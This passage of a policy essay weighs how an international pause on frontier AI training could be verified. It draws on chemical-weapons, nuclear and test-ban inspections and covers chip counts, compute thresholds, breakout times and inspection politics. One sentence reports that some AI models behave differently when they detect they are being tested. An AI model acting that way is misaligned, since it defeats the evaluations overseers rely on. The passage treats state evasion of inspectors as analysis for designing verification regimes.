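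| Evidence | What the host could do in time | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Stop it within seconds | Readings from meters or chips, if they were already recording |
| Checkpoints and training data | Delete them, or carry them out on a drive | Hashes that the verifier already has |
| Chips | Move them to another building | Empty racks, sales records |
| Cabling and cooling | Remove or rearrange some of it | Signs of roughly how much equipment the site could support |
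| Power records | Alter those kept on site | The electricity company's bills, thermal images |
| Staff | Coach them or send them away | What they remember |

Digital evidence is the easiest to destroy. If the disks are encrypted, deleting the key makes everything on them unreadable at once. A one-terabyte model also fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the rules for chemical weapons inspections would not let inspectors search the person carrying it.

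Chips take longer to move, but five days may be enough. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 100 chips weigh less than two tonnes and fit in one lorry. Ten thousand chips weigh about 160 tonnes and would need about ten lorries. If ten crews each removed a server every 15 minutes, they would finish in 31 hours, and the inspectors wouldn't reach the exits until hour 48. Satellites might detect the lorries, and the host would have to explain an empty hall with enough power for a small town, but inspectors couldn't tell from the hall whether anybody had trained a model there.

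Evidence of chemical weapons is harder to remove. Greengarden describes a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. In Syria, inspectors could still take samples from large, empty storage containers. But chlorine disperses quickly and leaves very little evidence, so inspectors have to arrive soon after an attack.

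Radioactive gases from a nuclear test also last long enough for inspectors who arrive within a week to detect them, if the gases reach the surface. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, and argon-37, which forms when neutrons hit calcium in the rock, has a half-life of 35 days.

A finished training run leaves no traces except the model and whatever records somebody kept, so the verifier has to arrange for records in advance. If a sealed meter has stored a year of readings, or the operator has committed to hashes of its work, inspectors can check past activity as well as present activity. Such records help only at sites that the verifier already monitors.

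At a hidden site, it's better for inspectors to check whether the chips are registered than to try to establish what they were doing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, any unregistered group of chips above the 16-H100 limit is a violation. An inspector would only have to find and count the chips, much as chemical weapons inspectors only have to find a sarin bomb, not prove that anyone meant to drop it. Chips can still be moved, so the notice period would have to be much shorter than five days, and everyone and everything leaving the site would have to be searched.

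Staff members' memories are the hardest evidence to erase. The OPCW learned about the 75 cylinders by interviewing people who had worked for the old government. But those people spoke after that government had fallen, and engineers still working on a secret government project would take a much bigger risk by talking to inspectors.

### When permitted work shares the machines

A registered data centre may run chatbots for paying customers, or military software, on the same chips as a secret training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules let the host log off computers and cover electronic equipment, because these rarely matter when inspecting a chemical plant. In a data centre, the same measures would prevent an inspector from checking what the chips were running.

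The arms-control practice of choosing inspection targets at random applies better to data centers. If a hall has 1,000 racks and 100 of them are training a secret model, 30 racks chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 100. But the host could stop the training on the chosen racks before the inspector reached them. The two sides would therefore have to preserve the evidence before choosing what to examine, perhaps by sealing copies of the disks and of the chips' memory. A trusted cluster could then compare the chosen copies with the declared work without revealing secrets to the inspectors.

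Freezing a commercial data centre would interrupt its services, so companies would want compensation for false accusations. Armed forces would object more strongly. They might let inspectors count the chips and measure the power supply, but this would show only what the machines could do. Exempting even one military cluster of 10,000 H100s would leave a large gap in the pause. A treaty could keep exempt clusters small, or require slow connections between small groups of chips.

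Managed access works best if the chips are meant to be switched off. Inspectors can then check the power supply and the seals, and the host can cover everything else.

A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation when honest states have more secrets to protect. Suppose that a violation is 20% likely and that 80% of violators would refuse an inspection. If only 10% of innocent states would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to 67%. If 40% of innocent states would refuse to protect their military secrets or models, a refusal raises it only to 33%. A 1998 US law already lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security. The United States would probably raise the same objection to an inspection of its military data centres.

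### Letting an alarm start the inspection

Most recent proposals for AI agreements include visits to data centres, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty provides for challenge inspections. Challenge inspections might go unused here too if they depended on one state accusing another.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest a way to trigger inspections without one government having to accuse another. The idea came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026 that used arms-control data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. A new international organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and an unusual pattern of computing would automatically give it the right to inspect. Inspectors would also make routine visits to the largest data centres and respond to requests from states.

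The proposal deals well with states' reluctance to accuse each other, which matters even more for a pause than for chemical weapons because the main suspects would be great powers. But it doesn't define an anomaly or estimate how often compliant data centres would produce one, and the system could fail on this point.

Kimpson and colleagues set their day-long power test to raise a false alarm on about one in every thousand days without a violation. If it worked that well outside simulations, 1,000 monitored data centres would produce about one false alarm a day. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, a team could spend eight days in the country per inspection, so inspecting after every alarm could keep eight teams in the field at all times. At 12 people per team, that would require 96 inspectors, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW has only about 100 in total. They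 also note that AI specialists can earn several times an inspector's salary, which would make it hard to hire more inspectors.

Inspectors would almost always find nothing. Hosts would resent the visits, and the inspectors might become careless. A violator could also cause false alarms to wear the inspectors down.

Investigating alarms remotely before sending anyone would reduce unnecessary inspections. The operator could explain what it was running, and a trusted cluster could repeat part of the work. If this cleared 99% of the false alarms, about four unnecessary inspections a year would remain. However, it would also clear some real violations. If it cleared a tenth of those that the power test caught, the probability of detecting a violation with the strongest disguise would fall from 87% to 78%. The reduction in inspections is probably worth that loss, provided the follow-up takes only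 hours and the operator can't delete anything in the meantime.

Inspectors who are already on site avoid the delay. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked that no banned missile left by lorry, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A few dozen of the largest data centres could have permanent teams, who would notice if anyone started removing servers.

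Permanent teams and automatic alarms would do little to detect a secret site with no meter. Grid data might reveal a large site, but a state can power a small one with on-site generators, and then the verifier needs a tip from a spy, a satellite analyst or an employee. A government would often have to decide whether to reveal that tip in order to get an inspection, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

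## Capability gains that need no large training run

AI systems could still improve even if inspectors found every chip, every meter worked, and no country trained a model above the compute limit. Developers could invent algorithms that need less compute, let existing models work longer on each problem, adjust them in small training runs, or give them better tools. A state could also steal a model better than its own. These gains are possible because the limit restricts compute, which inspectors can count, as a proxy for capability, which they can't.

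### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. They took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain in efficiency at a factor of roughly 2 to 6 per year.

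Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by using scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then fitted

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. By comparing models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, they found k = 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute. The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which models they used to find k, the answer ranged from 1 to 50.

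If F stays fixed in this formula, capability still rises by about 0.3 units a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year while compute was growing. Freezing the size of training runs would therefore have removed a little less than half the progress, assuming researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate.

Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers match an ability that an earlier model had. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a factor of 1.6 a year in a public contest to train a small model to a fixed score on eight H100s. The contest holds the data and model size constant, so it leaves out some of the ways developers save compute.

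If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at the limit L achieves what would take L × gᵗ today. The table applies this to the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Gain per year | Source | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Time until it is worth 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 15 years |
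| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 3 years |
| 60 times | MIRI | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 20 months |

Governments could lower the training limit as algorithms improved, but it would soon become unenforceable. If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, governments would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years. The largest group of chips that the draft treaty leaves unregistered can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

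The projections probably overstate progress during a pause, because the rates come from years in which researchers worked freely and the compute used to train the largest models grew about fivefold a year. The highest rate may also partly reflect distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. But distillation can't produce a model much better than the best one available. During a pause, it would mainly bring existing abilities to more developers and smaller groups of chips.

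### More from models that already exist

An existing model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer and works through many steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early models trained to reason this way gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute.

Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the algorithmic factor more exactly at 3.2. At that rate, a data centre with no new chips could do 33 times as much work of the same quality after three years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a dangerous amount of inference might require large groups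 of chips, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But if the treaty permits inference, inspectors who saw 10,000 chips spend a month on one problem would have no violation to report.

Small training runs can also change what a model does. After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model and apply reinforcement learning. For the language model in *EngGPT2* (2026), these last stages took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP out of a total of 5.7 × 10²², or 0.6%. That is about 1/28 of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. These stages took about 4,000 chip-hours, so 16 of the same chips could have completed them in about ten days.

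How much a run of this size can add depends on the model. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) measured the effect of further training on medical language models. In one family, each 10²⁰ FLOP improved the ranking of answers by 63 percentage points in the smallest model but only 5 in the largest. In another family, the largest model was slightly worse afterward. The study covers one narrow field and no models near the frontier, but it suggests that small runs are better at making a weak model useful for a particular job than at improving a strong one.

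Developers can also improve a model's tools without changing any weights. They might connect it to a search engine, let it run the code it writes, or write a program that splits a long task among several copies. These changes need only ordinary programming, so they leave no training signature. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single improvement made after the main training usually helps as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. That estimate covers more than tools. Too few developers publish how much compute they use after the main training for anyone to work out a reliable yearly rate.

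A state can acquire a new model without any training by stealing one. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and disks. If a state promised to delete a dangerous model, nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. Theft doesn't advance the frontier, but it can give a frontier model to a country that the pause was supposed to hold back.

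Governments are poorly placed to detect most of these gains. Ansari reviewed the rules of the European Union, the United States and Britain, and found that none of the three governments had an independent way to check whether developers had got round a compute threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread over several sites.

### What the nuclear proxies restrict

The nuclear test ban is a proxy too, because it forbids explosions but not weapons research. The activities it permits include computer modelling, research on weapon materials and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, according to the National Research Council. The nuclear powers have used such methods to maintain their arsenals since they stopped testing, and Russia and China have modernised theirs. France planned its newest warheads around a concept it had validated in its last series of tests, in 1995.

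The ban still restricts what states can build. The council concluded that states can be confident only in weapons similar to designs they have already tested. A compute limit might hold AI back in the same way, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and developers who couldn't do large runs wouldn't know which of their ideas would fail. But a developer can train a small model within the limit and find out how good it is by using it, whereas a weapons designer can't fully test even a small new warhead without an explosion.

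Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium restrict a more fundamental requirement. Every bomb needs a minimum amount of material, because a chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape. Clever designs reduce that amount, but eighty years of research have not made it negligible. A spy who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, which is hard to make in secret, while one who steals a model's weights needs only a few chips to run the finished model.

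### Whether AI has a critical mass

Training a capable model must take some minimum amount of compute. That minimum would be useful in a treaty only if it were large enough to detect and stayed roughly constant.

The best evidence for such a minimum is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, measured how much each had helped, and added estimates for those they couldn't test. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

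Most of the rest seems to come from two innovations that help more as training runs grow. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, the two account for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

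If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from a few old ideas that yielded larger gains as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have been far smaller if compute had not grown. In that case, a limit on training runs would also slow algorithmic progress.

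There are good reasons not to rely on this. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. They left out improvements made after the main training and did not test the effect of better data. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the gains, and observed in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, efficiency could improve by several more factors of ten before it levels off, even for small models.

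A dangerous AI model therefore seems to require a minimum amount of training, though an unstable one. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, and weapons laboratories know the figure. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a low limit. The evidence on small models suggests that such a limit would last longer than the higher estimates in the table imply, but no one can say whether for three years or fifteen.

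### Verifying a halt to research

Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research as well. Another reason for them, according to Tadepalli, is that AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. In a model of this process, progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't a probability, and the model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could slow progress. Slow growth in efficiency was the factor most likely to prevent runaway progress, so Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI should focus on efficiency.

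Research is much harder to monitor than training. Aaron Scher, who helped to draft the MIRI treaty, discusses the problem in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. An earlier study found that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. He lists 28 ways to check compliance, in four categories.

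| Purpose | Number | Examples | Mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spies, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | People |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, review of papers before publication | Both |
| Checking what registered chips do | 5 | Scanning training code and AI conversations, allowing only approved models | Machines |
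| Keeping dangerous technology from spreading | 3 | Securing weights, algorithms and data | Both |

The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects, and suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks of code and AI conversations. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar algorithms in training runs on registered chips, to stop a secret team from using those chips to scale up its discoveries.

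Making the research illegal might achieve more than any of these checks. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain would take a decade instead of a year, even at the higher figure. It would then take 30 years, not three, before a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match a 10²⁷ FLOP run that used the original methods. But criminal law deters companies and academics much better than it deters a government running its own secret project. AI systems may also take over most of the research, in which case a secret project would need chips but hardly any people, leaving few potential whistleblowers.

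These measures would restrict freedom a good deal. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that inspectors monitor, and get permission before publishing. Computer scientists in restricted fields would have to stop developing code in public, as they often do now. Ordinary users would lose privacy if software scanned every conversation with an AI model for forbidden research. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the current course is riskier. Rewards for whistleblowers threaten liberty much less than scanning conversations, and should come first. But the less compute a useful discovery takes, the more governments have to monitor people instead of data centres.

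### Obeying the rule without achieving its purpose

A pause could fail to stop AI from becoming more capable even if every state obeyed the compute limit. After five years, inspectors might correctly report that nobody had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. But at Epoch AI's rate, a run within that limit could by then achieve what takes 10²⁹ FLOP today.

Testing the models would be a more direct check. If training and research have stopped, new models shouldn't be getting much better, so a large unexplained improvement would justify an investigation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes such tests among its 28 methods but doesn't treat them as proof. Researchers can't reliably predict how capable a model should be for a given amount of compute and research, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Inspectors also need access to the model, which a state with a secret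 project won't give them.

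## How much cheating a pause can tolerate, and who decides

Since every method misses some violations, the parties to a pause have to decide how large a violation they must catch and how soon. Nuclear inspectors have long had explicit targets for both.

### How the IAEA sets its goals

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to set the size of a serious violation. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for waste during manufacture, so they differ from the smallest amount that can sustain an explosion.

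The deadline depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| What the state starts with | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other fresh compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months |

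These times are deliberately short because the agency assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with dummy materials and has built the rest of the bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time. The agency may allow more time in a state where it has concluded that nothing is undeclared.

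The goal at each facility is for inspectors to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has disappeared over an accounting period, including through many small removals. They must also check often enough to notice if somebody takes that much at once.

Inspectors may need more than one method to meet a detection goal. In the earlier example of a plant that receives 2,000 kg of plutonium a year, the accounts had a typical error of about 14 kg. If the inspectors accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, they would detect a loss of 8 kg from the accounts alone only about 14% of the time. They would depend on seals and cameras to detect the rest.

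### Breakout times for hidden chips

For a pause, the natural equivalent of a significant quantity is the limit on training compute. The equivalent of conversion time is breakout time, the time a violator needs to get from the start of cheating to the forbidden result. If N hidden chips each do s useful operations a second, they reach a limit of L operations after a time

t = L/(N × s)

The table assumes that s is 4 × 10¹⁴, which is 40% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

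| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Like the IAEA's figures, these assume a well-prepared violator whose data and code are ready, whose chips have fast connections and don't break down, and whose first attempt works. A real project would probably take longer. But Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, which would make each chip about 2.5 times faster than these figures assume. A violator could also start from an existing model. The draft treaty would limit further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, and 1,000 chips could do that much in under three days.

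Inspections are slow by comparison. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows five days between notice and access, and at Barzah in Syria inspectors waited more than five weeks. Suppose inspectors can stop a run 35 days after the first suspicion. Even if the verifier became suspicious on the first day, a site with 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP about six days before inspectors could stop it. A site with 10,000 chips aiming for 10²⁶ FLOP would still need more than eight months to finish at that point.

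The verifier probably won't become suspicious on the first day. If it has a 1% chance of discovering the site on any given day, it has a 3% chance of doing so during a three-day run, 25% during a 29-day run and 95% during a 290-day run. If it then needs 35 days to act, it can't stop the two shorter runs before they finish, but it can stop the longest one about 92% of the time.

The same formula gives the largest number of chips a verifier can safely miss. If discovery and access together take 90 days, the number is about 320 at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and 32,000 at a limit of 10²⁶. The higher limit is much easier to verify, but it also permits much more capable models. The parties could also choose the breakout time first, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did when they aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb.

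Late detection is also worth less for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can take it away, but a finished model can be in several places within hours. Daley writes that detecting a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning", and wants monitoring during training, fast challenge procedures and penalties that increase by stages. No penalty can guarantee that every copy is gone, but late detection still has some value, because a state that expects punishment may never start training, and anyone running the model on a large scale still needs a lot of chips.

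### Three inspections or seven

Engineers can estimate breakout times and detection probabilities, but governments decide what risk to accept. The best-known example is the failure to ban underground nuclear tests in 1963, when the Soviet Union would accept no more than three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven.

Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that American officials in the early 1960s usually discussed 20 inspections a year, enough to visit 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later considered 8 to 10 enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider 6 or even 5.

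Twenty inspections for 20% of the events implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose events at random, they would visit at least one test 14% of the time with three inspections, 31% with seven and 68% with 20. In practice they would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but seismologists couldn't establish scientifically that a 31% chance was enough and 14% was not.

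Each side had other reasons for its number. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position." His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and their opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed a treaty. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted that a ban carried some risk but thought having no ban was riskier. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the dispute, argued that better seismology had already made the American demand look unwarranted.

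The two sides may also have misunderstood each other. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a Soviet contact's claim that Khrushchev was convinced three inspections would satisfy the Americans. The contact also claimed that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him two or three would be enough.

Wiesner tried to find a formula that both sides could accept. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he pointed out that 38% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuril Islands, a remote area with no important military bases. The Soviet Union could keep its average of three inspections a year by allowing 15 across the whole country over five years, and could allow another 10 in the Kurils. With annual caps of four on the national quota and three on the Kuril quota, the Americans could make up to seven inspections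 in a single year.

The plan was ingenious, but Wiesner wasn't sure that the Soviet Union wanted a test ban at all. On 15 July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Three weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty that left underground tests legal. The gap between three and seven inspections may therefore have been as much a result of the disagreement as its cause.

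Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* follows the American debate about test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that common assumptions about verification made stable agreements harder to reach. In Daley's summary, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable views, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. Both sides of the debate drew on real uncertainties. Opponents of a ban could assume that muffling an explosion was easy and treat any chance of it as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters could stress how hard muffling was and what a cheater would lose if caught.

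The standard can also change when a new government takes office. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspection. The administration then judged that at least two earlier agreements did not meet the new standard.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification rules of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The treaty banning biological weapons scored 19, while START I, a treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to politics, and note that the two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict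 checks from each other. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty allows inspectors to do, not how well it worked. Still, they suggest that governments don't base verification on danger alone.

### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state might refuse inspections even if it intended to comply. Inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see weaknesses that their own government could exploit. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, monitoring deters secret cheating when

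[λ + d(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that cheating succeeds within one period, d is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being punished. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war, and it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the expected loss of that reward, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

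For example, suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. Then d must be at least 33% if G is 50 and at least 67% if G is 80, so monitoring must be closer when a secret AI model is worth more.

That sets a minimum for transparency, and the inspected state's security sets a maximum. If inspections reveal too much, the monitoring state may prefer to use what it has learned in an attack or an arms race. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

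Two assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's model don't fit AI very well. The first is that a successful violation becomes public at once, whereas a state could keep a trained AI model secret. The second is that one period of cheating has only a small chance of success, so the other side has time to react. With a breakout time of three days, the second assumption would require checks every few hours.

Historical cases show how much the trade-off between verification and security can matter. In the 1990s, the Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes, and American officials took this as evidence that it was still hiding something. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed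 how low its stocks were. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could track without inspections.

The trade-off can also become less severe. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later agreed on narrower access, and the Americans devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. Because both the inspection methods and Soviet opinion changed, the case doesn't show which mattered more.

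Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 technologies in *Dual Use Deception* to find which cause the most trouble for arms control. They compare how easy it is to tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles | Warships, military aircraft |
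| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems |

States have controlled many technologies in the first three groups. They accept intrusive nuclear inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone" because inspectors need deep access to facilities that hold many unrelated secrets. They expect AI to fall into this group and consider the obstacles to controlling its military uses insurmountable.

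Their prediction doesn't apply directly to a pause, because the verifier only has to find out whether anyone is training a model, not whether the model is military or civilian. That is fairly easy if the chips are switched off, harder if they may run inference, and hardest if small training runs are legal too. But the same data centre may serve banks, chatbots and the armed forces, so inspections could still expose a great deal of sensitive information. A pause that requires a shutdown is outside the dead zone, while one that permits most work on the same chips is close to it.

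Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess. Other states could then respond only after harm had occurred, which would defeat the purpose of a pause meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Baker and Daley both draw on arms control but expect different things. Baker considers the foreseeable obstacles to using mechanisms built into chips to verify AI treaties. For each obstacle, he looks for a nuclear agreement that states accepted and that worked despite a problem at least as difficult.

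The first obstacle to verification is secrecy. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The second is cost, though by Baker's rough calculation, inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than the nuclear safeguards states already accept. The third is the lack of precedents for AI, whereas the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker's optimism depends on preparation, above all on secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets.

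Daley thinks these obstacles make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides. This leaves the other side with more doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and learn more from them as its analysis improved.

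Daley exposes a weakness in Baker's method. Baker compares AI with agreements that states adopted and that succeeded, which gives little weight to the many negotiations that failed over inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union managed some difficult verification problems, but in 1963 they couldn't agree on a few visits a year to earthquake sites. Even if states have overcome each obstacle in some agreement, they may not be able to overcome all of them in one treaty. Baker's preparations were also still far from complete in 2026, since on-chip logs were not secure against a determined owner and nobody had built a cluster that two rival states both trusted.

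Past arms-control agreements are also evidence against Daley's argument. Negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. According to Coe and Vaynman, improved satellites made the 1972 agreement possible because neither side had to let inspectors in. The missile-factory sensor made another agreement easier by revealing less. Daley's cycle is therefore most likely when a verifier can reduce its doubts only by collecting more sensitive data. Daley gives no example of this happening in an AI negotiation, and says the argument depends on both sides wanting some monitoring.

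For a pause, Baker's view seems more convincing if the limit is high or most chips are off, because inspectors could then count chips, check seals and tolerate some errors. Daley's view seems more convincing if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and inference is still running, because a few hundred missing chips would matter and opponents could always exploit the remaining doubt by pointing to another 300 chips that might exist.

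Daley and Baker agree that states should start work on verification before they have a treaty. Baker wants governments to begin with an incomplete system and strengthen it later, while Daley wants rival states to test methods together, measure what each method detects and what information it leaks, and publish how uncertain the results are. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles. Joint tests wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, but they would make it harder to invent technical objections late in a negotiation. Political change may also help. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can make states more willing to sign agreements, some with intensive verification.

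### When one company pauses

A company could stop training without waiting for a treaty. Others would have to decide whether to believe it, and most would have no right to check. The company's government could pass a law or impose conditions that gave inspectors access. Cloud providers could examine their own records of the chips it rented, but rival companies and foreign governments could only ask the company for access.

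Governments can already make a company stop offering a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company had to disable them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Customers can easily confirm this kind of suspension because the models stop responding, but they wouldn't notice if a company stopped training or secretly resumed it.

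A rival company that was considering a pause of its own would want to know more than whether one data centre had stopped. It would need to know:

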